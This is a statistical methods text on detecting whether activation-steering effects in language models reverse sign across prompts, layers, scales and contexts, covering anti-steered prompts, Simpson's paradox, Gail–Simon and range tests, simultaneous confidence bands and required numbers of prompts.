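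Some test designs leave out these prompts. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.42 million steered responses from three models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They excluded any prompt-concept pair for which the unsteered response already showed the concept. This makes sense if the aim is to count successes that steering caused. But when a judge only records whether a concept is present, only responses that already show the concept can lose it, so a researcher looking for reversals has to keep those pairs.

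Another response is to steer only when the prompt seems to need it. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, note that steering every turn can damage answers that were already correct. They multiply each steering vector by a detector's output between 0 and 1, so ordinary questions are barely steered. Their unsteered 4-billion-parameter model gave in to user pressure in 570 of 600 conversations, and gated steering made it hold out longer in 551 of those. This count is more informative than an average score, but on its own it doesn't show how many of the other 19 conversations were unchanged and how many got worse; the paper evaluates harm separately.

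One warning sign Braun looks for in the training data is low *directional agreement*, meaning a low average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation differences averaged to make it. When those differences point in many directions, they partly cancel, and the steering vector is short. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable.

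The other warning sign is poor separation between positive and negative examples along the steering direction, measured as

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2]

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections of the two groups and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. A high d′ means that the groups barely overlap. Datasets with higher agreement or higher d′ had fewer anti-steered prompts.

These measures predict how many prompts in a dataset will go wrong, but not which ones. Raising directional agreement also seems unlikely to fix the problem. When Braun added instructions or worked examples to the training prompts, agreement rose, but steering remained about as unreliable. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between the size of the activation gap and the average trait score under steering. This conflicts with Braun's results less than it appears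 to, because a raw gap ignores the spread within each group, and the trait score is a level rather than a change. Both of Braun's measures take little compute at any layer, but Braun tested them only at layer 13, so it would be premature to use them to dismiss a reversal at another layer.

### How a few prompts can reverse a layer's average

Let q be the share of anti-steered prompts at a layer, g the average gain among the other prompts and l the average loss among the anti-steered ones. The average effect is then

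(1 − q)·g − q·l

which is zero when q = g / (g + l). Near this point, a small change in q is enough to change the sign.

Suppose g is 1.0 logits and l is 1.2 logits at both layer 12 and layer 13, so the average turns negative when q exceeds about 45%. If 44 of 100 prompts are anti-steered at layer 12 and 48 are at layer 13, the averages are +0.03 and −0.06 logits. A chart of these averages would show a sign reversal between neighbouring layers, but not how many prompts reversed. Both columns of the next table are consistent with these averages.

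| Response at layer 12, then at layer 13 | Few prompts switch | Most prompts switch |
|---|---|---|
| Intended, then intended | 52 | 8 |
| Intended, then anti-steered | 4 | 48 |
| Anti-steered, then intended | 0 | 44 |
| Anti-steered, then anti-steered | 44 | 0 |

With few switches, the reversal involves four prompts, and reading those four makes more sense than looking for a mechanism that distinguishes the layers. With many switches, 92 of the 100 prompts respond in opposite directions at the two layers, which would be a striking result that the small averages badly understate.

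The right-hand column is extreme, but vectors that perform similarly on average do sometimes help different prompts. Braun compared vectors built from the seven prompt types for the same behaviours at the same layer. For many pairs of prompt types, the vectors' effects correlated above 0.8 across datasets. Across individual samples, the correlations were much more mixed, and the effects of vectors built from five worked examples correlated negatively with those of several other types.

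Averaging can also hide a reversal completely. If half of the prompts gain 1 logit at layer 10 and lose 1 at layer 20, while the other half do the opposite, the average effect is zero at both layers even though the effect changes sign on every prompt.

Pooling contexts can also hide a reversal. In the CAA experiments with system prompts, the refusal vector's effect is about +0.05 when pooled over the three conditions, even though it was negative in one of them.

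### Logits and probabilities

Panickssery and colleagues averaged the probability of the matching answer, while Tan and colleagues averaged the logit difference, partly because it is likely to respond more linearly to changes in activations. For a choice between two answers, one can be converted into the other:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

where p is the probability of the matching answer after the two answers' probabilities have been rescaled to add up to 1. A higher m always gives a higher p, so the conversion is *monotone*. But the two averages can still have opposite signs, as two invented prompts show.

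| | Unsteered probability | Steered probability | Change in logits | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.50 | −0.12 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | +2.00 | +0.04 |
| Average | 0.725 | 0.685 | +0.75 | −0.04 |

If steering lowers the logit by 0.5 on prompts with a probability near 0.50 and raises it by 2 on prompts near 0.95, its average effect can be positive in logits but negative in probability, even with the same model, vector and prompts. This happens because the smaller logit change near 0.50 changes the probability more than the larger one near 0.95.

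A monotone change of scale preserves the sign of each prompt's effect, so prompt 1 falls and prompt 2 rises in both units. It also preserves the share of anti-steered prompts, which depends only on those signs. But the sign of the average can change when some prompts rise and others fall, because the new scale alters how much each prompt's movement counts toward the average.

The average effect of steering is positive on every increasing scale if, at every possible threshold, at least as many prompts score above the threshold with steering as without, and more do at some threshold. The two prompts don't meet this condition, because steering lowers the number above 0.45 from two to one but raises the number above 0.97 from zero to one. A researcher can check the condition by plotting the share of prompts above each threshold, with and without steering, and seeing whether the curves cross.

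In a related problem from medical statistics, the choice of measure can determine whether an effect appears to differ between subgroups. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) discusses a trial of ultrasound scans for infants with suspected hip problems. Scanning reduced the share of infants who went on to any hip treatment from 97% to 68% where clinical suspicion was strong, and from 32% to 28% where it was moderate. The interaction is highly significant when the effects are measured as differences (28 and 4 percentage points, P < 0.001), but not significant when they are measured as ratios (0.71 and 0.86, P = 0.14). The paper concludes that changing the measure can usually remove a quantitative interaction, in which effects differ only in size, but not a qualitative one, in which they differ in direction.

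That reassurance applies only partly to steering. In the trial, each group's result is a single rate, so if the rate falls, the difference, the ratio and the odds ratio all show a fall. The same holds when a researcher labels each response as a refusal or not and compares refusal rates. But when each prompt has a continuous score, the researcher converts the scores before averaging them, so even the sign of a group's average effect can depend on the scale. An apparent qualitative interaction between two contexts may then disappear when the researcher switches from probabilities to logits.

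They advise choosing the measure before seeing the data, and picking the one on which the effect is most likely to be the same in every subgroup. For steering, the logit difference is a reasonable choice if the vector shifts logits by a similar amount whatever the starting probability. Average probability is closer to how often users would see the behaviour. Reporting both takes almost no extra work. If their signs differ, the direction of the effect varies across prompts, and the researcher should report that variation instead of choosing the scale with the more interesting sign.

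Even for a single prompt, an intervention's effect can have opposite signs when measured by raw probability and by logit difference, because raw probability is not a monotone function of the logit difference. Suppose answers A and B each start with probability 0.40, with the rest on other tokens, and steering lowers A to 0.30 and B to 0.10. The logit difference in favour of A rises by 1.1, but the probability of A falls by 0.10.

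### Outputs that drop out of the average

Researchers often have to discard outputs they cannot score. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. The model writes out its search and ends with an expression that should equal a target number. They found directions in the activations that predicted whether the reasoning was correct, but steering along them did not consistently improve the reasoning. Steering also changed how often a program could parse the model's final expression. If a researcher drops the expressions the program cannot parse, the steered and unsteered averages come from different sets of problems.

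This can lead to *Simpson's paradox*, in which an effect has one sign in every subgroup and the opposite sign when the subgroups are pooled. Suppose a test has 500 easy and 500 hard problems. The unsteered model often runs out of tokens on the hard ones. The steered model usually finishes them, but it tends to answer the easy ones without writing the expression in the required format. The table compares success among parseable outputs with success among all outputs.

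| Problems | Unsteered, parseable | Steered, parseable | Unsteered, all | Steered, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 320/400 = 80% | 85/100 = 85% | 320/500 = 64% | 85/500 = 17% |
| Hard | 20/100 = 20% | 100/400 = 25% | 20/500 = 4% | 100/500 = 20% |
| Both | 340/500 = 68% | 185/500 = 37% | 340/1,000 = 34% | 185/1,000 = 18.5% |

Among parseable outputs, the success rate is five percentage points higher with steering on both easy and hard problems. The pooled rate still falls from 68% to 37%, because easy problems make up 80% of the parseable outputs without steering and only 20% with it.

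Trusting the subgroup rates, the usual advice for Simpson's paradox, would be a mistake here because they also leave out the unparseable outputs. The 100 easy problems that the steered model answered in the right format may not resemble the 400 that the unsteered model did. Once the researcher counts unparseable outputs as failures, the apparent small, uniform improvement becomes a qualitative interaction, with success falling by 47 points on easy problems and rising by 16 on hard ones.

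Even this result depends on what the unparseable outputs contain. If all 400 unparseable answers to easy problems were correct but badly formatted, the steered model's true success rate on easy problems would be 97% rather than 17%. When the possible range is that wide, the researcher needs to improve the parser or read a sample of the unparseable outputs before interpreting any sign.

In a layer sweep, the same problem can arise at every layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* excludes a prompt's steered and unsteered outputs together, which keeps the comparison fair within one layer. But if steering makes outputs unusable for different prompts at layer 10 and layer 20, the effects at those layers are still computed on different sets of prompts. The researcher can compute the effect twice, once on all prompts with failures counted and once on only the prompts with usable outputs at every layer.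 If the sign at either layer differs between the two calculations, missing outputs may be producing the reversal.

For a behaviour such as refusal, an incoherent response should have its own category because it is neither a refusal nor a helpful answer. Fan and colleagues similarly label each response as under-steered, successful or over-steered, where over-steered means that the model no longer answers the prompt coherently. As steering strength increased, the share of over-steered responses kept rising, while the share of successful ones rose and then fell. An average over only the coherent responses would miss the rise in over-steered ones. A study of reversals would also need a category for responses that lose a concept they had before, which these labels don't include.

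### Plots that keep the prompts visible

The most useful plot for a single layer has one point per prompt, with the unsteered score on the horizontal axis and the steered score on the vertical axis. White and Elbourne use the same kind of graph for subgroups of patients. Points above the diagonal moved in the intended direction, and points below it are anti-steered. Converting both axes from logits to probabilities moves the points, but none of them cross the diagonal. Colouring the points by context or answer letter shows whether the anti-steered prompts have something obvious in common. If most of the anti-steered prompts had unsteered scores near the top of the range, the pattern resembles what Im and Li found.

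For 512 test problems scored as right or wrong, Nwadike and colleagues plot the problems that steering improved and those it worsened as bars in opposite directions. A vector that fixes 40 problems and breaks 40 others has the same average effect as one that changes nothing, but only the first produces bars.

Neither plot tracks individual prompts from one layer to another. To do that, the researcher needs to measure the same prompts at both layers and count how many changed sign, as in the table for layers 12 and 13. Setting a minimum effect size beforehand helps exclude trivial reversals, such as a change from +0.01 to −0.01 logits. The same count works for contexts if each question appears in every context. If the contexts contain different questions, the researcher can't observe individual reversals and can compare only the two distributions of effects.

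## Testing whether two effects have opposite signs

Suppose steering raises a behaviour by 0.40 logits in one context and lowers it by 0.12 in another. The estimates have opposite signs, but the true effects may not, because the estimates depend on which prompts were sampled. The *standard error* of an estimate measures how much it typically varies between samples. If the standard errors are 0.10 and 0.08, dividing each estimate by its standard error gives z-scores of 4.0 and −1.5. By convention, an effect is statistically significant when its z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

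### Significant, different, opposite

The table shows three invented pairs of effects, with standard errors in brackets. Each context has its own prompts, so the estimates are independent.

| Effect in context A | Effect in context B | z for A | z for B | z for the difference | What the data support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.20 (0.08) | +0.10 (0.08) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.9 | Steering works in A |
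| +0.40 (0.10) | −0.12 (0.08) | 4.0 | −1.5 | 4.1 | Steering works in A, and the effects differ |
| +0.40 (0.10) | −0.24 (0.08) | 4.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 | The effects have opposite signs |

Effects of +0.20 in A and +0.10 in B, each with a standard error of 0.08, are no evidence that the contexts differ, because the difference is 0.10 with a standard error of √(0.08² + 0.08²) = 0.11. A researcher might still write that steering works in A but not in B, since only the effect in A is significant. Medical researchers often make this mistake. Tanniou and colleagues cite a review in which 21 cardiovascular trials claimed a subgroup effect, and 14 of those claims rested on separate tests within the subgroups.

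A test of the difference, known as an interaction test, fixes this but doesn't show whether the effects have opposite signs. In MERIT-HF, a trial of metoprolol for heart failure, the death rate on the drug was 1.05 times the rate on placebo among American patients (95% interval 0.71 to 1.56) and 0.55 times the rate on placebo elsewhere (0.43 to 0.70). The interaction test gave p = 0.003. Setting aside that the regulator chose the comparison after seeing the data, this is good evidence that the drug helped Americans less. It is hardly any evidence that the drug harmed them, because the American interval runs from a large benefit to a large harm.

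The trial of hip scans showed that whether effects differ in size can depend on the scale. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods to assess treatment effect heterogeneity in general parametric regression models*, give an example in which a drug raises the response rate from 33% to 80% in one group and from 4% to 25% in another. The gain in percentage points is larger in the first group, the ratio is larger in the second, and the odds ratio is 8 in both. A steering vector that shifts every prompt by the same number of logits would produce the same pattern. With enough prompts, a researcher who tested for a difference in average probability would always find an interaction.

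### The Gail–Simon test

Gail and Simon's likelihood ratio test uses an effect estimate Dᵢ and its standard error σᵢ from each of k groups, and assumes that the estimates are independent and roughly normal. The null hypothesis is that no two true effects have opposite signs.

Start with the possibility that no true effect is negative. The version of it that fits the data best sets each true effect equal to its estimate where the estimate is positive, and to zero where the estimate is negative. The positive estimates then fit perfectly, and each negative one misses by Dᵢ/σᵢ standard errors. Squaring these misses and adding them gives

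Q− = Σ (Dᵢ/σᵢ)², over the groups with Dᵢ < 0

By the same reasoning, the possibility that no true effect is positive misses by

Q+ = Σ (Dᵢ/σᵢ)², over the groups with Dᵢ > 0

The null hypothesis allows either, so its best fit has the smaller miss. For normal estimates, twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is exactly

Q = min(Q+, Q−)

A large Q means that the data contain strong evidence of a positive effect and also strong evidence of a negative one.

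The critical value has to hold for the least favourable set of true effects that contains no reversal. In that set, one group has an enormous effect and the other k − 1 have none. If the enormous effect is positive, Q+ is huge, so Q equals Q−, which adds up the squares of whichever pure-noise z-scores happen to be negative. Each of the k − 1 has an even chance of that. When h of them are negative, the sum of their squares follows a chi-square distribution with h degrees of freedom, so the p-value is a weighted mixture:

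p = Σ B(h; k − 1, ½) · P(χ²ₕ > Q), for h = 1 to k − 1

where B(h; k − 1, ½) is the probability of h heads in k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. SAS's *Gail-Simon Test for Qualitative Interactions* uses the same formula. Setting p to 0.05 and solving for Q gives the critical values.

| Groups | p-value | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ½ P(χ²₁ > Q) | 2.71 |
| 3 | ½ P(χ²₁ > Q) + ¼ P(χ²₂ > Q) | 4.23 |
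| 4 | ⅜ P(χ²₁ > Q) + ⅜ P(χ²₂ > Q) + ⅛ P(χ²₃ > Q) | 5.43 |

For the effects +0.40 and −0.12, Q+ is 4.0² = 16 and Q− is 1.5² = 2.25. The smaller value is below the critical value of 2.71, and p is half of 0.134, or about 0.07. So the effects clearly differ (the z-score for their difference is 4.1), but the data don't show a reversal.

With two groups, the Gail–Simon p-value is the one-sided p-value of the weaker effect, so a strong positive effect cannot make up for weak evidence of a negative one. (The critical value 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the one-sided 5% cutoff for a z-score.) For MERIT-HF, the published intervals imply a p-value of about 0.40.

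The test's result can also depend on the scale used to measure the effects. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) reproduces data on four groups of patients from the 1985 paper. The effects, measured as differences in the share of patients free of disease after three years, are +0.163, −0.114, −0.047 and −0.151. These effects and their standard errors give Q+ = 4.28 and Q− = 10.94, so p is about 0.09. When the effects are measured as log relative hazards, their signs stay the same, but the smaller sum rises to 6.52 and p falls to about 0.03. Similarly, a steering experiment analysed in both probabilities and logits could pass the test on one scale and fail it on the other, even if each average effect has the same sign on both scales.

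Sources define Q− differently, so the labels in published software are worth checking. Boos and colleagues and SAS use Q− for the sum over the positive effects. *Enrichment Bayesian design for randomized clinical trials using categorical biomarkers* (Vinnat and Chevret, 2022) uses it for the sum over the negative ones. The minimum of the two sums is the same either way. But SAS also prints a separate p-value for each sum, and its manual links a small p-value for Q− to negative differences even though its formula for Q− adds up the positive ones.

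### Other tests, and how often they miss a reversal

The range test looks only at the extremes. Piantadosi and Gail (1993), in *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions*, declare a reversal when the largest z-score is above some cutoff C and the smallest is below −C. The least favourable case is again one enormous effect and k − 1 zeros, so C solves

1 − Φ(C)ᵏ⁻¹ = 0.05

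where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The cutoffs are 1.64, 1.95 and 2.12 for two, three and four groups.

Suppose one of four contexts has a strong positive effect. If one other context has a z-score of −2.2 and the remaining two are positive, the range test detects a reversal, but Q− is 4.84, below the Gail–Simon threshold of 5.43. If two contexts each have a z-score of −1.8 instead, Q− is 6.48, so the Gail–Simon test detects the reversal but the range test does not. Piantadosi and Gail therefore recommend the range test when few groups have the opposite sign and the Gail–Simon test when several do.

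Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014), in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, found this advice less useful than it sounds. In their simulations of trials with seven centres, the two tests performed about equally well when the centres were similar in size, and the Gail–Simon test did better when they were not. An *extended range test*, which Tanniou and colleagues attribute to Li and Chan, works through all the ordered z-scores in steps instead of only the two extremes.

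Both tests miss most realistic reversals in medicine. Boos and colleagues simulated trials with 200 patients in five or ten subgroups. The tests detected the reversal in 54% to 82% of trials when some subgroups had large effects in each direction, but in only 4% to 19% in the other four patterns, where the negative effects were smaller than the positive ones. In one of those four patterns, the ordinary interaction test detected a difference in effects between subgroups in 77% of trials, while the Gail–Simon test detected the reversal in 4%.

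They also prove an upper limit on the power. With ten equal centres and enough patients for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, the Gail–Simon test has at most a 35% chance of finding a reversal when two centres have an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction. With only one such centre, the limit is 22%. A non-significant result from either test is therefore weak evidence that every effect has the same sign.

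Part of the problem is that the tests are designed for a worst case that the data may be far from. In simulations with no reversal, they gave false alarms in at most 4% of trials, and often in none. Less cautious methods make worse errors. One such method, a "pushback" procedure, found reversals in up to 31% of simulated trials that had none.

Boos and colleagues suggest measuring the *interaction magnitude* instead, which is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups divided by the size of their average. They treat values above 0.5 as important. The measure had more power in every simulation, but a high value doesn't show that a reversal exists. If half the groups benefit and half are unaffected, the value is well above 0.5 even though no effect changes sign. A high value can still show that an average is a poor summary, which is useful to know about a steering vector.

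The ratio method, which Tanniou and colleagues credit to Kitsche and Hothorn, divides one effect by the other. A negative ratio means the effects have opposite signs, and its size shows how large the contrary effect is relative to the other. For effects of −0.12 and +0.40, the ratio is −0.30, with a 90% interval from about −0.75 to +0.03. The interval just includes zero, which agrees with the Gail–Simon result, and it is more informative than a p-value of 0.07. Kitsche describes this added detail, rather than greater power, as the method's main advantage. The method works badly when the denominator could be zero, because the interval can then become infinitely wide.

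Vinnat and Chevret simulated trials of 800 patients in which a treatment cut deaths from 50% to 20% in one group and had no effect in the other. A ratio rule singled out the group that benefited in 99% of trials, compared with 71% for a Bayesian rule built on the Gail–Simon statistics. Because the treatment harmed neither group, the ratio rule's higher power here is for detecting a difference in the size of the effects, not opposite signs.

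Bayesian methods can estimate the probability of a reversal. Bayman and colleagues begin with a prior distribution in which subgroups respond similarly, then update it with the data. They apply this to IHAST, a trial of cooling patients during surgery for brain aneurysms. Good outcomes were more common with cooling among men (69%, against 57% without) and slightly less common among women (64%, against 66% without). The effect of cooling differed between men and women (p = 0.03), but the reversal was not significant under either the Gail–Simon test or the range test (p > 0.2). The estimated probability of a reversal rose from 16% before the data to 64% after.

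That method performs badly when many effects are zero. In simulated trials with real effects in two centres and none in the other five, 61% passed a demanding Bayesian threshold for a reversal. Steering vectors often have no effect at many of a model's layers, so a sweep across layers could easily produce similar data. Bayman and colleagues also tried setting the thresholds so that the error rate averaged 5% over the prior distribution. In an example with three centres, this lowered the critical value of the Gail–Simon statistic from 4.23 to 0.00000019, so almost any disagreement in sign would count as a reversal. This approach makes sense only if one is confident that true effects are rarely close to zero.

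Prompts also differ in continuous characteristics, such as their length or how strongly the unsteered model favours the matching answer. Dukes, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Tests of Treatment Effect Homogeneity for Policy-Makers*, developed a test for such characteristics. They search a large class of rules that select patients by their characteristics for one that selects a group with a positive total effect and another that selects a group with a negative one. The test finds a reversal only if the one-sided tests for both effects are significant, using critical values that account for the search. A badly chosen class of rules makes the test less likely to find a reversal but doesn't increase false alarms in large samples. Roth and Simon (2018), in *A framework for estimating and testing qualitative interactions*, use regression to test whether the response curves with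 and without treatment cross.

Dukes and colleagues have to estimate how each patient would have responded to the treatment not given. A steering researcher who uses greedy decoding can use the observed effect on each prompt directly in the calculation.

Searching for contexts and then testing them on the same prompts is riskier than fixing the contexts in advance. Bi and colleagues call groups fixed in advance and groups found in the data "different inferential objects". In *Comparing internal and external validation in the discovery of qualitative treatment-subgroup effects*, Olsen, Stechuchak and Steinhauser (2019) searched 26 characteristics of 135 seriously ill patients for subgroups that responded in opposite ways to two therapies. For anxiety, patients with a strong sense of meaning in life did better with guided conversations about their lives, and the rest did better with relaxation.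 The same search in a second trial of 149 patients produced different subgroups, and the original effects turned out to be exaggerated.

### Layers share their prompts

The standard Gail–Simon p-value assumes independent estimates. This is reasonable when each context has its own prompts, but effects at two layers of a model are normally measured on the same prompts. A prompt that is unusually easy to steer at layer 12 will often be easy to steer at layer 13, so the two estimates are positively correlated. The same happens when a researcher runs one set of questions under several system prompts.

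A useful starting point is a number dᵢ(ℓ) for each prompt i and layer ℓ, such as the directional part from the mirror test. The estimate for a layer is the average of these numbers over n prompts, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n.

If the researcher has chosen a pair of layers beforehand and predicted which effect is positive, the z-score must be above 1.645 at that layer and below −1.645 at the other. If there is no reversal in the predicted direction, at least one effect does not have its predicted sign, and its z-score passes the threshold at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other layer to pass as well cannot raise that rate, however the two estimates are correlated, so the test needs no further correction for using two layers.

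Naming the direction of the reversal helps keep the error rate at 5%. If both true effects are zero and the estimates are perfectly negatively correlated, each of the two possible reversals has a 5% chance of appearing, so a researcher who would accept either one has a 10% error rate.

Correlation has a large effect on the test for a difference. Suppose the estimates +0.40 and −0.12 come from two layers with a correlation of 0.6. The standard error of the difference is

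√(0.10² + 0.08² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.08) = 0.082

and the z-score for the difference rises from 4.1 to 6.3. The evidence for a negative effect at the second layer has not changed at all, and its one-sided p-value is still 0.07. Sharing prompts therefore makes it easier to show that layers differ without making it any easier to show that they have opposite signs.

Applying the standard Gail–Simon test to a whole sweep is a mistake. In the extreme case, one of 32 layers has a strong positive effect and the other 31 have no effect and perfectly correlated estimates. Noise can then push all 31 estimates below zero together, and Q− counts the same evidence 31 times. The test falsely reports a reversal about 18% of the time instead of 5%. Bayman and colleagues mention extending the test to two correlated estimates, but a sweep needs a method that handles all the layers together.

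The number of prompts can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. If a researcher fills 20 templates with 50 names each, the 1,000 prompts are not independent, so the standard error should be calculated from the variation between templates. Repeated random samples from the same prompt should be grouped for the same reason.

These standard errors also treat the steering vector as fixed, so they account for variation across prompts but not across vectors built by the same method. To make a claim about the method, the researcher has to rebuild the vector from resampled training pairs and repeat the sweep.

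### One band for the whole sweep

If the researcher did not choose a pair of layers in advance, they can draw a *simultaneous confidence band*, a set of intervals that should contain the true effects at all layers at once in 95% of experiments. With ordinary 95% intervals, the 95% applies to each layer separately.

The band comes from resampling prompts. Put the numbers dᵢ(ℓ) in a table with one row per prompt and one column per layer. Draw n rows at random with replacement, keeping each row whole so that the correlation between layers survives. Compute the average D*(ℓ) and standard error s*(ℓ) at each layer in the new table, and record the largest standardised error:

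T* = max over ℓ of |D*(ℓ) − D(ℓ)| / s*(ℓ)

where D(ℓ) is the average in the original data. After several thousand repetitions, let c be the value that T* exceeds 5% of the time. The band is

D(ℓ) ± c · s(ℓ)

where s(ℓ) is the original standard error. The sweep shows a reversal if the interval at one layer lies entirely above zero and the interval at another lies entirely below it. If the prompts fall into clusters, the researcher draws whole clusters instead of single rows.

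For 32 layers, c would be about 3.16 if the layers were independent and about 1.96, the single-layer value, if they were perfectly correlated. It usually falls between the two, and resampling finds it without a model of the correlation. The band is less reliable with only a few dozen prompts, or with a yes-or-no measure that steering rarely changes. If the measure doesn't change for any sampled prompt at some layer, the standard error there is zero, so the interval has zero width even though the effect is still uncertain.

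A researcher who wants to show only that a reversal exists somewhere in the sweep, not to establish the sign at each layer, can use a less strict cutoff. This takes a one-sided 95% band for the positive effects and another for the negative ones, because if there is no reversal, only one of the two bands can give a false result. With 32 independent layers, the cutoff falls from 3.16 to 2.95. This is the range test, with a cutoff that adapts to the correlation.

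Testing for a difference between layers before drawing the band is unnecessary. Bayman and colleagues report that statisticians usually recommend this test, but found almost identical results with and without it in their simulations. *Simultaneous confidence intervals for the interpretation of primary and secondary effects* (2022) proposes skipping the test in factorial experiments and reporting simultaneous intervals for the pooled effect and the effect at each level of the second factor. In a steering sweep, the average over all layers can be another column in the table.

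With many contexts, counting the effects in each direction may be more useful than identifying every one. Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*, compute lower limits on both counts at once. For example, they might find that steering helps in at least seven of twenty topics and hurts in at least two, even if the data are insufficient to identify which two. Positive limits on both counts establish a reversal. Their main method assumes independent estimates, so it suits topics with separate prompts better than layers tested on the same prompts. They also describe a more conservative alternative, which applies Holm's correction to all the one-sided p-values and works under any correlation.

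### Reversals too small to matter

Steering experiments can use so many prompts that even very small effects are statistically significant, which is rarely a problem in clinical trials. With 100,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 1 logit, an effect of −0.01 logits has a z-score of −3.2. Heller and Solari quote the statistician John Tukey's argument that the effects of any two treatments always differ "in some decimal place". A steering vector's effect probably always differs from zero in the same way, so with enough prompts nearly every layer will have a significant sign, and some of those signs will disagree.

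The remedy is to choose a smallest effect that matters, m, before running the experiment. A meaningful reversal then requires one effect above +m and another below −m. For a pair named in advance, the two tests become

(D₁ − m)/s₁ > 1.645 and (D₂ + m)/s₂ < −1.645

With m = 0.10, effects of +0.40 (standard error 0.10) and −0.20 (0.08) have z-scores of 3.0 and −1.25 against +m and −m. Against zero, the second z-score would be −2.5. The data are therefore evidence of a reversal, but not of one large enough to matter. With a simultaneous band, showing a reversal that large requires one interval above +m and another below −m.

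Under such a rule, the probability in IHAST that cooling helped one sex and harmed the other falls from 64% to effectively zero. Bayman and colleagues took a difference of 10 percentage points in good outcomes as the smallest that would justify the complications of cooling. With that threshold, almost all the probability was split between a meaningful benefit for men only (48%) and no meaningful effect on either sex (52%). The original 64% had come almost entirely from the possibility of slight harm to women.

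The function in R Documentation's *Gail-Simon Test* accepts a "clinically meaningful difference" alongside the estimates and standard errors. The test by Dukes and colleagues instead checks whether some effects are above a threshold δ and others below it. When δ is positive, the effects below it may still be positive. To show meaningful effects in both directions, a researcher would need separate thresholds at +m and −m, where m is the smallest meaningful effect.

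For steering, one way to choose m is to measure the effects of matched control directions, such as random vectors of the same length. A random vector will push the behaviour slightly up at some layers and slightly down at others, and with enough prompts those effects will also be statistically significant. Suppose the directional part of the effect is smaller than 0.08 logits in either direction for 95% of random vectors. A reversal from +0.05 to −0.05 is then within the range that random vectors produce, however small its p-value. If the question is practical, m should instead be the smallest change in behaviour that would affect a decision about using the vector, provided this is larger than the effect of random vectors.

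A threshold also lets us argue against a reversal, which a non-significant test alone does not. For the effect of −0.12 with a standard error of 0.08, the 90% interval runs from −0.25 to +0.01. If only effects beyond −0.30 matter, the data rule out a meaningful negative effect, but if effects of −0.10 matter, the data don't settle whether there is one.

### How many prompts to use

The number of prompts depends mainly on the weaker of the two effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect δ in a one-sided 5% test, the researcher needs

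n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the per-prompt effects and 0.842 is the normal value that corresponds to 80% power. For δ = −0.1 and σ = 1, this comes to about 620 prompts. The table gives approximate numbers for other effects with the same standard deviation. All of them assume that the positive effect is strong enough to pass its own test almost every time.

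| True weaker effect | Pair named in advance | Same pair, effect must be beyond −0.05 | Two-sided band over 32 independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 2,470 | No number is enough | 6,390 |
| −0.10 | 620 | 2,470 | 1,600 |
| −0.20 | 155 | 275 | 400 |

If the positive effect is also weak, the researcher needs more prompts. With true effects of +0.1 and −0.1, each of two independent tests on 620 prompts has an 80% chance of passing, so both pass only 64% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 840 prompts. It takes somewhat more if the layers share prompts and their estimates are positively correlated, because a sample that raises the positive estimate tends to raise the negative one toward zero.

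For a yes-or-no measure such as refusal, each prompt's change from the unsteered run is −1, 0 or +1. Suppose steering stops the model refusing on 6% of prompts and makes it start refusing on another 3%. The average change is −3 percentage points, and the standard deviation is √(0.09 − 0.03²) = 0.30. The required number of prompts is again a little over 600.

The test for a difference rarely determines how many prompts an experiment needs. Tanniou and colleagues describe a rule of thumb that a trial large enough to detect the overall effect can usually detect a difference between two subgroups if that difference is twice the overall effect. When two equal groups have effects of opposite signs, the difference is always more than twice the average, because the effects offset each other in the average but their sizes add up in the difference. A researcher who chose the number of prompts to detect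 the difference would therefore have too few to establish the sign of the weaker effect.

Published steering tests vary widely in the smallest effect they could detect. Braun and colleagues used 500 test samples per dataset, which gives 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations. Panickssery and colleagues used 50 questions in their system-prompt experiment, which gives the same power only for effects of about 0.35 standard deviations or more. Their refusal score fell by 0.03, which would pass even a single one-sided test only if the standard deviation of the changes were below 0.13.

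## Chance reversals when many layers and contexts are searched

A vector that has no effect at any of a model's 32 layers will still quite often appear to raise a behaviour at one layer and lower it at another. If a researcher tests each layer separately at the two-sided 5% level, noise gives each layer a 2.5% chance of a significant positive result and a 2.5% chance of a significant negative one. With m independent layers, the chance of finding at least one of each is

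P = 1 − 2 × 0.975ᵐ + 0.95ᵐ

The probability of a chance reversal is about 0.1% for two layers, 3% for eight and 30% for 32. Testing four strengths at each of the 32 layers gives 128 results, and the probability would be 92% if they were all independent.

If an effect is real but weak, its estimate can have the wrong sign. The table assumes that steering has the same positive effect at all 32 layers, so every negative estimate in it is an error.

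| True effect at every layer | Average number of negative estimates | Chance of at least one negative estimate | Chance of significant results in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Almost 100% | 30% |
| +1 standard error | 5.1 | 99.6% | 5% |
| +2 standard errors | 0.7 | 52% | 0.1% |
| +3 standard errors | 0.04 | 4% | Almost 0% |

A chart with five of its 32 bars below zero is therefore what to expect from a vector that works weakly and equally well everywhere. Whether an effect counts as weak depends on the number of prompts, because the standard error shrinks from 0.14 standard deviations of the per-prompt effects with 50 prompts to 0.04 with 620.

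Significance tests reduce the number of wrong signs but don't eliminate them. If the true effect is half a standard error above zero, the estimate will be significant about 8% of the time, and roughly one in eleven of those estimates will be negative.

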